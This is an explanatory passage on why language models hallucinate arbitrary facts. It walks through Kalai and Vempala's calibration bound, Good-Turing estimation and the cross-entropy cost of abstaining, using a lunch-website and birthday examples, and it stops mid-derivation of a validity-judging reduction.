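# Hallucination as a useful capability: how language models handle facts that follow no pattern

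## What it means for a language model to guess a fact

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes answer a question with a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In a typical case from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all wrong.

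Most people who work on hallucinations want fewer of them, but some people have defended them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a San Francisco conference in September 2023 that hallucinations had value and were part of the "magic" of systems like ChatGPT. Oliver Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, replied that humans manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong.

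Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, so a model that has not stored the date can only guess or decline to answer. Can guessing such facts be a useful ability, and if so, for what?

### Predicting text and generating it

Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech supplied much of the theory on this question. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as nothing more than a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write D for the distribution, and take a text of just three tokens, a, b and c. Then

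$$D(abc) = D(a) \times D(b \mid a) \times D(c \mid ab)$$

The left side is the probability of the whole text. The right side multiplies together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it, so a longer text only adds more factors. This means the same model can both predict and generate text. It predicts by giving the probability of each possible next token in a text that somebody else is writing. To generate text, a program draws the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

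Suggesting words to a typist and writing a sentence unaided have different aims. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a place called Salumeria because of its glowing reviews. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps with "salad" next to it. The typist knows what the lunch was, so they can pick the right word and save a few keystrokes. If the model uses the same probabilities to write the whole sentence unaided, it will produce a person, a dish, a restaurant and a day that sound right together, but the sentence will almost certainly be false.

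### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make the real text less surprising. The usual measure of surprise is cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

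Here p is the source of the real texts, x is a text drawn from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gave to x. The loss is zero if the model gave the text probability 1, rises as that probability falls, and is infinite if the probability was 0.

Suppose a text is about to state the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data, and all 365 dates are equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of −ln(1/365), or about 5.90, whatever the date turns out to be. A model that puts half its probability on 10 September and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates has a loss of only 0.69 when it is right, but it is right one time in 365. Its loss is otherwise 6.59, which makes the average about 6.57. The even spread gives the lowest average loss available, since the text is going to contain a date and any probability placed on something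 else is wasted.

Some writers therefore describe all of pretraining as practice in guessing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls "prediction" the polite term for it. His example is a sentence about going out with "my friend Mr." followed by a blank. A surname must come next, but the sentence contains no clue to which one, so "Smith" is as good a guess as any.

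Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Among other things, it teaches the model to abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a competing "known answer" feature that switches this circuit off, and the model answers. An unknown name, "Michael Batkin", leaves the circuit on. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the "known answer" feature for Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess. The model could therefore still produce a guess after post-training, but it no longer did so by default.

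### Guesses, hallucinations and abstentions

The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed from these papers, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

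The difference between a guess and a hallucination matters a great deal for arbitrary facts. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A guess is an answer that the model gives a low probability of being right, even if it turns out to be right. If a model with no information about a person's birthday replies "10 September", the reply is always a guess. On average, it is also a hallucination 364 times out of 365, and the other time it is true but no better grounded. "I'm not sure, but perhaps 10 September" is a guess but not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. Some hallucinations are not guesses, because a model may give high probability to a falsehood that its training data repeated many times.

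Kim and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but failed to retrieve it. They put the same question to the model in many equivalent wordings and settings. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible and call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. Wrong answers about an unrecorded birthday should be confabulations. However, the test is less reliable for facts like this than for most, because a model that guesses many different dates may hit the right one by luck, and that date would then count as stored knowledge.

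### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A systematic fact follows from a rule that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala's example is that 17 is less than 252,395. Perhaps nobody had ever written that inequality down, but anyone who understands numbers can produce it correctly. Spelling and grammar are systematic in much the same way. A model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects can apply the rule in a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

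An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday or Alexa Wilkins's lunch, has no such rule behind it. Formally, Kalai and Vempala call pieces of information arbitrary when the facts in the training data don't help identify which of the unseen ones are true. OpenAI makes the same point with pet photographs. A program trained on millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" can learn to sort new ones reliably. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm, however advanced, will do well on new pets, because the photographs contain nothing to learn from.

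A language model can know an arbitrary fact if the fact is repeated enough in its training data. Albert Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as a stranger's, but Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get it wrong, because it appears repeatedly in the training data. The same is true of the capitals of countries. However, storing one birthday doesn't help a model predict another.

The boundary also depends on what a model can learn about the world. Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because their habits are too systematic. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's surname is evidence of their country of birth but doesn't determine it. A guess about such a fact can be more accurate than a random one and still be wrong most of the time.

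### Calibration and the weather forecaster

Even when there is no pattern to find, a guess can be judged by the probabilities attached to it. Statisticians have a minimum standard for probabilities, called calibration, which they usually illustrate with weather forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid describes a forecaster as well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

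Dawid also pointed out that calibration guarantees little. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who announces "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster announces 90% on a fifth of the days and 15% on the rest, which also averages to 30%, and it rains at the announced rates. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a lower cross-entropy, about 0.40 per day compared with 0.61 for the first.

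The best anyone can do to predict an unknown person's birthday is to give all 365 dates equal probability, much like a forecaster who always announces the yearly average. A model's probabilities for such a fact can therefore be as good as possible and still not help someone who wants to know the date.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models meet this standard. Because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with one meaning, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, models fresh from pretraining were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that training tends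 to remove mismatches between confidence and accuracy when the correction is simple enough to learn. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would lower its cross-entropy.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, systematically broke calibration, as did having the model write out its reasoning before it answered.

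### Holding many answers and stating one

So a pretrained model can assign sensible probabilities to possible answers without knowing which is correct, but giving one of those answers is different. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race between five horses, with Ajax at 40% to win, Benji at 38%, Cody at 18%, Dusty at 3% and Ember at 1%. Someone who believes these probabilities isn't mistaken whichever horse wins, but if they state flatly that Ajax will win, they have a 60% chance of being wrong.

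People can express some of their uncertainty in how they word a guess. "Ajax or Benji" has a 78% chance of being right but is less informative than "Ajax". The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that people make this trade between accuracy and informativeness when they guess. The trade works badly for an unknown birthday, because "some time in September" is still wrong about eleven times in twelve, and an answer broad enough to be safe covers most of the year.

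When generating text, the program automatically draws one date from the 365 possibilities, and the result reads as if somebody had looked it up. The words "born on 10 September" don't show that the date had a probability of 1 in 365. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and is not by itself conveyed to the user.

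Much of the praise for hallucination overlooks the difference between assigning probabilities to many continuations, which every language model must do, and telling somebody a falsehood, which a model can avoid by abstaining. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do", and that people apply the label only when the output turns out to be factually wrong. This is a fair description of the machinery, since the same process produces true and false sentences, but it uses one word for both the probabilities and the falsehoods. An argument that the probabilities are valuable doesn't establish that the falsehoods are valuable too.

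### Three tests of usefulness

Guessing can be called useful if it improves the prediction of text, as measured by cross-entropy, if it raises a model's score on an examination or benchmark, or if it benefits the person who asked. Most people have the last meaning in mind.

Guessing the unknown birthday has a different result on each. For predicting text, the best policy is to put some probability on every date. On a quiz that takes no points off for errors, a blind guess earns 1/365 of a point on average and a blank earns nothing, so guessing is slightly better. The user who wanted to send a card ends up with the wrong date 364 times out of 365 and has no reason to doubt it. Guesses do help the typist with the phone keyboard all day long, because the typist can see at a glance which suggestion is right and easily ignore a wrong one.

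Kalai and Vempala, whose work is mainly about predicting text, prove that a well-calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. This explains why models guess, but Kalai and Vempala are not recommending it. They write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also call hallucination an unintended outcome of how developers train and evaluate models, and cite OpenAI's ranking, which places a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and Vempala would like a model that can tell arbitrary facts from systematic ones, so that it would freely produce an inequality nobody has written down before but would not invent the title of a book.

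## An unrecorded lunch: why a good predictor invents facts

Kalai and Vempala turned the contrast between suggesting words to a typist and inventing Alexa Wilkins's lunch into a theorem. They posted it online in November 2023 and published it in June 2024 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

Most language models give at least a tiny probability to every possible string, so most of them will eventually produce a falsehood. That would hardly matter if it happened once in a billion sentences, but the theorem sets a minimum for the share of a model's output that is false. This minimum depends on the training data and on how well calibrated the model is, not on its architecture. Generating text one word at a time does not cause these falsehoods either, since training a model to predict words is statistically the same task as training it to predict whole documents.

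### A website full of lunches

To make conditions as favorable to the model as they could, Kalai and Vempala assumed that the world never changes, the training data contains no errors, and nobody asks a trick question. Researchers had often blamed hallucinations on mistakes and outdated claims in the training data, so ruling these out isolates a different cause.

The basic unit is the factoid, an arbitrary and plausible piece of information that may be true or false. Each document contains at most one factoid, though many documents can word the same factoid differently. The training data consists of n documents drawn independently from one source. The share of the source's documents that contain factoid y is p(y), and the share of the model's unprompted output that contains it is g(y). F is the set of true factoids, and H is the set of false ones, the hallucinations. O is the set of factoids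 in the training data, and U is the set of all the others. The training data has no errors, so U contains every hallucination, along with any facts the training data missed.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a fact in this setting is anything the source can produce, so a report of a lunch that took place but that nobody would ever write about counts as false. Kalai and Vempala adopt this definition for convenience, and their result holds without it but requires more notation.

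Suppose the source is a website where people post their lunches. The posts concern 1.44 million lunches, each of them one person's meal on one date, and every lunch is equally likely to come up. There are 1,000 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, so each lunch has one true combination and 999,999 false ones. This fits the assumption that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, which Kalai and Vempala write as

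$$|F| \leq e^{-s}\,|H|$$

The number s measures how rare the facts are. On the lunch website, e^(−s) is about one in a million, so s is about 13.8.

The most important assumption is regularity. Strict regularity means that someone who has read all the training data would consider every unseen factoid equally likely to be true, and would expect each one to be equally frequent in the source. Some facts can still be more common than others. In one of the paper's examples, the true factoids are picked at random and then ranked in a random order, with the top-ranked fact appearing far more often than the rest. This world is still perfectly regular, because the training data gives no clue to which unseen factoids are true.

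The lunch website isn't perfectly regular. Once a post reports that Alexa had tuna at Salumeria on Tuesday, the other 999,999 combinations for that meal are ruled out, while all the combinations for somebody else's unreported meal are still possible. A looser version of the assumption allows for this difference with a number r. The likeliest unseen factoid may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and up to r times as frequent. Kalai and Vempala cap r here at the number of people times the number of dates. It reaches that maximum when the training data has recorded every lunch but one. If the data has recorded half of them, r is about 2.

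### Calibration over facts, not words

A weather forecaster is calibrated over days. A language model can be calibrated over words, but this cannot be what forces it to hallucinate, as the old trigram models show. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, and it is naturally calibrated over words. If "sandwich" follows "a tuna" 60% of the time in ordinary text, the model gives it about 60%. But by the time it reaches the name of the restaurant, the diner and the dish are no longer among the two words it uses, and its sentences soon stop making sense. Kalai and Vempala observe that hallucination was never a major problem for trigram models because they mostly generate gibberish, which doesn't state anything that could be false.

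The probability of a sentence also differs from the probability of the lunch it describes, because people can report the same lunch in many ways.

Calibration over factoids avoids both problems. Take all the factoids to which the model gives the same probability, and call this group B. The model is calibrated if, for every such group and every factoid y in it,

$$g(y) = \frac{p(B)}{|B|}$$

where p(B) is the share of the source's documents that contain any factoid in the group and |B| is the number of factoids in it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 lunches a probability of 0.2%, or 20% in total. It is calibrated on them if those 100 lunches really do make up 20% of the posts, even if one of them is far more popular than the other 99. A trigram model fails this test badly, since nearly all of its output contains no factoid at all while nearly all of the posts contain one.

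Miscalibration is the distance between g and the averages on the right-hand side, measured as the largest gap between their total probabilities for any set of factoids. It runs from 0 to 1. If the 100 lunches made up only 15% of the posts and the rest of the model's output fell into one other group, miscalibration would be 0.05. Real models rarely give two factoids exactly the same probability, so the paper also sorts factoids with similar probabilities into b bins, each with roughly the same share of the model's output. The theorem holds for any number of bins.

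Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. Like the forecaster who announces the yearly average every day, a model that picks uniformly among all possible lunches is perfectly calibrated, yet almost everything it writes is false.

It is harder to establish whether real models meet the requirement, because nobody can list every factoid a large model might produce. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues give indirect evidence, but they tested short answers to questions, while the theorem covers everything a model would write unprompted. Their explanation also assumes that pretraining finds the simple corrections that would lower cross-entropy, and only partial proofs support this assumption. In December 2025, Vempala presented later work with OpenAI colleagues and said that any local optimum of the next-word prediction loss has the kind of calibration the later work requires.

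### Estimating what is missing

The probability that a calibrated model should give to lunches it has never seen depends on the missing mass, p(U). This is the probability that the next document from the source contains a factoid absent from the training data. It can be estimated from the training data alone, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good published the method in 1953.

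In an example with ten posts, three report Alexa's tuna sandwich, two report Ben's soup, two report Chloe's salad, and the other three each report a lunch that appears in no other post. The singleton rate, which is the share of posts whose lunch appears exactly once, is therefore 3/10. The Good–Turing estimate is that the eleventh post has a 30% chance of reporting a lunch that isn't among the six already seen.

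This works because, if we hide each post in turn, the other nine contain its lunch when the post is about Alexa but not when it is one of the three singletons. The hidden lunch is new to someone who has read only the other nine posts in three of the ten trials. The average singleton rate over many samples of n documents is therefore exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 documents, and it exceeds the average missing mass after n documents by at most 1/n.

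Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million posts, the singleton rate is within 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, for any source.

Variety alone is a poor guide to the missing mass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) illustrates this with training sets of four materials, sorted by the elements they contain. A set with two iron–oxygen and two silicon–oxygen materials has the same variety as a set with one iron–oxygen and three silicon–oxygen materials, because each has two kinds among four examples. But the singleton rate is 0% in the first set and 25% in the second.

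### The bound

Kalai and Vempala's simplest result, Corollary 1, is for a strictly regular world. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$g(H) \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p) \;-\; \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side, g(H), is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's output that contains a false factoid. The hatted MF is the singleton rate. δ is the chance that the inequality fails because of an unlucky draw of the world or of the training data.

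A million training posts from the lunch website would cover about half of the 1.44 million lunches, and about half of the posts would describe a lunch that appears in no other post. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the terms are as follows.

| Term | What it measures | On the lunch website |
|---|---|---|
| MF (with hat) | Singleton rate | 0.50 |
| Mis_b(g,p) | Miscalibration | 0 if the model is perfectly calibrated |
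| 3e^(−s)/δ | Allowance for the few unseen factoids that are true | 0.0003, or 0.0006 with r = 2 |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) | Allowance for sampling error in the singleton rate | 0.0062 |

For worlds that are only roughly regular, a companion result multiplies 3e^(−s)/δ by r. A perfectly calibrated model of the lunch website must therefore hallucinate in at least 49.3% of what it writes. The paper's introduction rounds some of the constants inconsistently, but the corollary is clear. Miao and Kearns (2025) note in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* that both allowances are negligible with realistic amounts of data, so the bound reduces to the singleton rate minus miscalibration. They then test this relationship experimentally.

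The same inequality implies that a model of the lunch website must have a miscalibration of at least 0.39 to hallucinate in only 10% of its output.

The 50% figure follows from the made-up numbers for the website, and Kalai and Vempala also only imagine that half of real lunch posts might be unique. They do answer the objection that hardly anything can appear just once in a training set that covers much of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicate documents, and in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows. The facts that come to mind easily are those many people have written about, but the web also holds the minutes of countless public meetings, full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

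The bound also applies separately to each kind of fact, using that kind's singleton rate and slightly larger allowances. A model might have to invent many lunches but few references to books and articles, because those references usually appear in several places.

### Why the bound holds

Kalai and Vempala begin the proof by fixing the training data. The algorithm then produces its model, and they draw the truth last, from among all the worlds that fit the data. The overall probabilities are the same as if they had fixed the truth first and then drawn the training data. But in this order, the model is complete before it is settled which unseen lunches are real, so no algorithm can favor the real ones. The rest of the argument has four steps.

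1. The source itself puts probability p(U) on unseen factoids. By the Good–Turing estimate this is at least the singleton rate minus the allowance for sampling error, except with probability δ/3.

2. A calibrated model must put nearly as much probability on unseen factoids as the source does. It may pool some unseen lunches with recorded ones and give them all the same probability, which can shift some probability from the unseen to the recorded. However, the unseen vastly outnumber the recorded, so this shift averages at most e^(−s). A miscalibrated model can fall short by a further amount, which is at most its miscalibration.

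3. Very few unseen factoids are true. Under strict regularity each has the same chance of being true, and this chance is at most |F|/|U|, which is no more than e^(−s). However the model spreads its probability over U, the part that lands on true factoids therefore also averages at most e^(−s).

4. Everything the model writes from U is either true or a hallucination, so

$$g(H) = g(U) - g(F \cap U)$$

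where F ∩ U is the set of unseen facts. The shift from pooling and the lucky guesses together average at most 2e^(−s). Markov's inequality, a standard result, turns this average into a guarantee: a quantity that is never negative exceeds its average divided by 2δ/3 with probability at most 2δ/3. Dividing 2e^(−s) by 2δ/3 gives the 3e^(−s)/δ in the corollary, and the two chances of failure, δ/3 and 2δ/3, add up to δ.

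The second step depends on calibration. A good predictor gives unseen lunches a total probability close to the share of future posts that will report one. Those posts will all describe meals that happened. But when a program samples from the predictor's probabilities, its sentences about new lunches are spread over a million combinations per meal, and all but one of these are false.

### Memorizing and mixing

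Kalai and Vempala use a simple algorithm to show that calibrated models need not hallucinate much more than this. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Store every factoid in the training data and compute the singleton rate.
2. With probability equal to the singleton rate, pick an unseen factoid uniformly at random.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the stored factoids uniformly at random.
4. Write out a document that contains the chosen factoid.

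After the ten posts above, the algorithm would invent a lunch 30% of the time and report one of the six stored lunches the other 70%. Each stored lunch has a probability of about 11.7%, so Alexa's sandwich is no more likely to be reported than a lunch that appeared once.

The algorithm hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, since it writes something new only that often and may occasionally be right by luck. It is also nearly calibrated. Its output falls into just two groups, seen and unseen, and Good and Turing's estimate makes the total for each group about right. With probability at least 1 − δ its miscalibration is at most

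$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.0073 for a million posts at 99% confidence. This holds in any world, regular or not. Nobody would want to use the result as a language model, because it ignores how common each fact is and takes no care over its wording. It does establish that a calibrated model can hallucinate at close to the singleton rate, so no general proof can raise the minimum by much.

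### Can a model escape by being badly calibrated?

OpenAI's later paper on hallucination gives two trivial examples of models that never hallucinate: one always answers "I don't know", and the other only repeats documents from its error-free training data. Neither contradicts the theorem. On the lunch website, the model that repeats old posts gives no probability to unseen lunches, which will make up half of all future posts. Its miscalibration is about 0.5, which lowers the bound to about zero.

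Kalai and Vempala show that any model can be altered to output the single word "yay" 99% of the time and behave as before the other 1%. The altered model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Yet its loss on a real document rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than the loss of 5.90 that even the best predictor incurs on one unknown birthday. The increase is trivial for a long document, whose total loss may run into the thousands. So a low cross-entropy doesn't by itself force a model to hallucinate. The "yay" model is poorly calibrated, however, and moving the wasted 99% back to its original outputs would lower its loss on every real document. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so one would expect it to make this kind of improvement and produce calibrated models.

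Being badly calibrated doesn't help on its own, though. Das and Srivastava studied what happens without any assumption about calibration, using a quantity they call the innovation rate, g(U), which is the share of a model's output that did not appear in its training data. If no world has more than K facts and every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − δ

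$$g(H) \;\geq\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

For the lunch website, even allowing for r = 2, at least 99.98% of the new lunches the model reports will be false, at 99% confidence. The reasoning resembles the third step of the earlier proof. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen lunches, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones, because nearly all unseen lunches are false. If it puts all its probability on one unseen lunch, it will almost certainly be wrong, because it has no way to pick a true one.

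The model that repeats old posts avoids hallucinating because it never writes anything new, and the "yay" model rarely hallucinates because it seldom writes anything new. Calibration matters because a calibrated model has to write new things. A model miscalibrated in the other direction, reporting unseen lunches 90% of the time, would hallucinate far more than a calibrated one.

Das and Srivastava also tried dropping the frequency part of the regularity assumption, keeping only the assumption that unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. Under that weaker assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound includes an error term that grows with n, and on the lunch website this term is far too large for the bound to be useful. The newer bound removes n but divides the missing mass by K + 1. With 1.44 million facts and a missing mass of one half, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is less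 than one in a million. So the weaker assumption is enough to show that hallucinations persist however much data there is, but guaranteeing a rate close to the singleton rate still depends on the stronger one.

### Creatures of habit

Real lunches are more predictable than the ones on the imaginary website. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that people with predictable eating habits make r prohibitively large, and that models might learn these habits and hallucinate less.

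The theorem is fragile here because r depends on the single most likely unseen factoid. If one of the website's users is certain to have the same lunch tomorrow, r jumps from 2 to about two million and the bound becomes useless, although the share of falsehoods in the model's output hardly changes. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by leaving out users who always eat the same lunch and applying the bound to everyone else. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide in advance which facts are arbitrary.

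Uzunoglu and colleagues loosen the assumption in a more useful way. They were interested in scientific discoveries, which are by definition true statements missing from the training data, and they noticed that strict regularity leaves almost no probability for any. So they divide the unseen statements in two. Most remain arbitrary, as before. The rest form a "frontier" of candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between two constants, α and β. If γ is the average probability of the candidates a model actually produces, weighted by how often it produces them, then

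$$\frac{\text{expected true output from the frontier}}{\text{expected false output from the frontier}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose each regular customer has their usual lunch on 80% of days. A model that reports the usual lunch for days it has no record of will write four true sentences for every false one. Under strict regularity, the false sentences would outnumber the true ones by about a million to one. A partial pattern can therefore make guesses far more accurate, but they are still unreliable, and the model has no way to identify which of its five sentences is false. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, which makes their formulas less useful for predicting an actual rate.

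Facts also overlap, which the model of separate factoids ignores. If the training data includes a report that Alexa ate a sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, it follows that Alexa has eaten at Salumeria. A language model could correctly state this even if no document ever did. Kalai and Vempala list this overlap among the limitations of their work, as an example of mildly systematic facts.

They are less sure about documents that contain several facts. When they set out the model, they describe the limit of one factoid per document as a convenience that further notation could remove. In their closing discussion, however, they allow that several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the lower bounds would not apply. They don't suggest how, but the facts in a document might constrain each other. For example, a post that mentions the bill, the weather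 and the waiter's name could be about fewer restaurants. Most real documents contain many facts, so this is a bigger gap between the theorem and practice than the assumption of clean training data, since errors in the data would probably add to the hallucinations.

### Why hallucination is still avoidable

The theorem applies only to models that are calibrated and that write freely from their probabilities, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and Vempala would expect even a "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy, because intelligence doesn't help a model work out the details of an unrecorded lunch. A model with a different goal can behave differently. Vempala said in the talk on the work with OpenAI that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

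Kalai and Vempala cite two charts from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration in practice. The charts compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards, while the same stage of training reduced hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice exam is not the calibration over factoids that the theorem requires, so the charts are only suggestive.

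The argument also doesn't apply to details that a model invents when it summarizes or translates a document. Anyone with the document can check the result against it, and a program could discard the versions that contain invented details, so there is no statistical reason for those errors to persist.

A model generating its own posts for the lunch website has nothing to check them against, and once it starts a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday, it has no good way to avoid finishing it. OpenAI's later paper, which recovers the bound as a special case, adds questions and the option of saying "I don't know". Pretraining alone does little to teach a model to use that option mid-sentence, because people who post their lunches rarely stop to say they don't know what they ate.

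## Unlisted birthdays: guessing when the model could say it does not know

A model writing unprompted posts for the lunch website can't easily abandon a sentence about Alexa Wilkins, but a chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday can give "I don't know" as a complete and correct reply. Models often guess anyway. In a test from OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays for Kalai even though the researchers had told it to give a date only if it knew.

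Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has learned to predict its training data well will still make up birthdays, even if the data contains no errors and plenty of "I don't know" replies. They published the final version of this work in *Nature* in April 2026.

### What abstaining costs a predictor

Suppose the training data contains many exchanges in which somebody asks for a person's birthday. In half of them, the person replying knows the date and gives it correctly. In the other half, they don't know it and reply "I don't know". The model then has to predict the reply to a question about someone whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data. The best prediction puts 50% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 50% evenly over the 365 dates, at about 0.14% each.

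If a program draws its replies from these probabilities, it gives a date half the time, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so 49.9% of its replies are false. A more cautious model might put 99% on "I don't know" and share the last 1% among the dates, which would cut false replies to about 1%.

The cautious model is the better chatbot but the worse predictor. The table gives each model's cross-entropy in bits, which means taking logarithms to base 2. (The loss of 5.90 on an unknown birthday, calculated earlier with natural logarithms, is 8.51 bits.)

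| | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 50% | 99% |
| Probability of each date | 0.137% | 0.0027% |
| Loss if the text says "I don't know" | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Loss if the text gives the date | 9.51 | 15.16 |
| Average loss | 5.26 | 7.59 |
| Share of replies that are false | 49.9% | 1.0% |

The cautious model's loss is about one bit lower when the text abstains and more than five bits higher when the text gives a date. On average its loss is 2.33 bits higher, so the calibrated model typically gives the real text about five times as much probability. In this sense, guessing helps prediction. A model that always abstained would do even worse, because its loss would be infinite the first time a date appeared.

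If q is the probability of abstaining, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 q \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-q) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 365$$

The last term is the loss from not knowing the date, and it is the same for every q. The other two terms are smallest when q is one half, the rate at which abstentions appear in the text. Recognizing that a name is unfamiliar therefore doesn't lower the loss any further, because the calculation already assumes an unlisted person, and the best prediction is still that a date will follow half the time.

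Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people who write down a birthday mostly know it. When a writer does say "I don't know", it reflects gaps in the writer's knowledge rather than the model's. A well-calibrated model would learn to abstain on exactly the birthdays it lacks only if writers were ignorant of the same ones, and writers don't know what is in the training data. During post-training, developers can find out which questions the model gets wrong and then write examples that answer those questions with "I don't know".

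The 49.9% also depends on how a program turns probabilities into a reply. Kalai and colleagues assume that it draws a reply at random according to those probabilities. A program that always picked the most likely reply would say "I don't know" about every unlisted birthday, because that reply has a probability of 50% and each date has only 0.14%. The model's predictions would be just as good as before.

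This fix is fragile, though, because programs generate replies piece by piece. Suppose the texts gave a date 95% of the time and wrote the month first. "I don't know" would still be the most likely complete reply, at 5% compared with 0.26% for each date. But about 8% of replies would begin with "January", so a program that picked the most likely word at each step would start with a month and then have to invent a day.

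### Judging whether an output is valid

Kalai and colleagues reach their general result through a different task, in which a program reads a possible output and decides whether it is valid. They show that any language model can also be used to make this decision, so if the decision is hard, the model must make errors when it writes. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

The version without questions is simpler. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors. Every text in the training source is valid, and p(x) is the probability that the source produces x. To test a judge, toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, show the judge a text from the source, and if it lands tails, show it an error picked uniformly from E. The probability of seeing x in the test is

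$$D(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is valid} \\ 1/(2|\mathcal{E}|) & \text{if } x \text{ is an error} \end{cases}$$

where |E| is the number of errors. The language model judges by a simple rule: it accepts x if its own probability for x is above 1/|E|, and rejects x otherwise. This threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and spread its output evenly over them.

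Write err_iiv for the share of test examples that the judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid") and err for the share of the model's own output that is erroneous. T is the set of outputs the judge accepts. For any language model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

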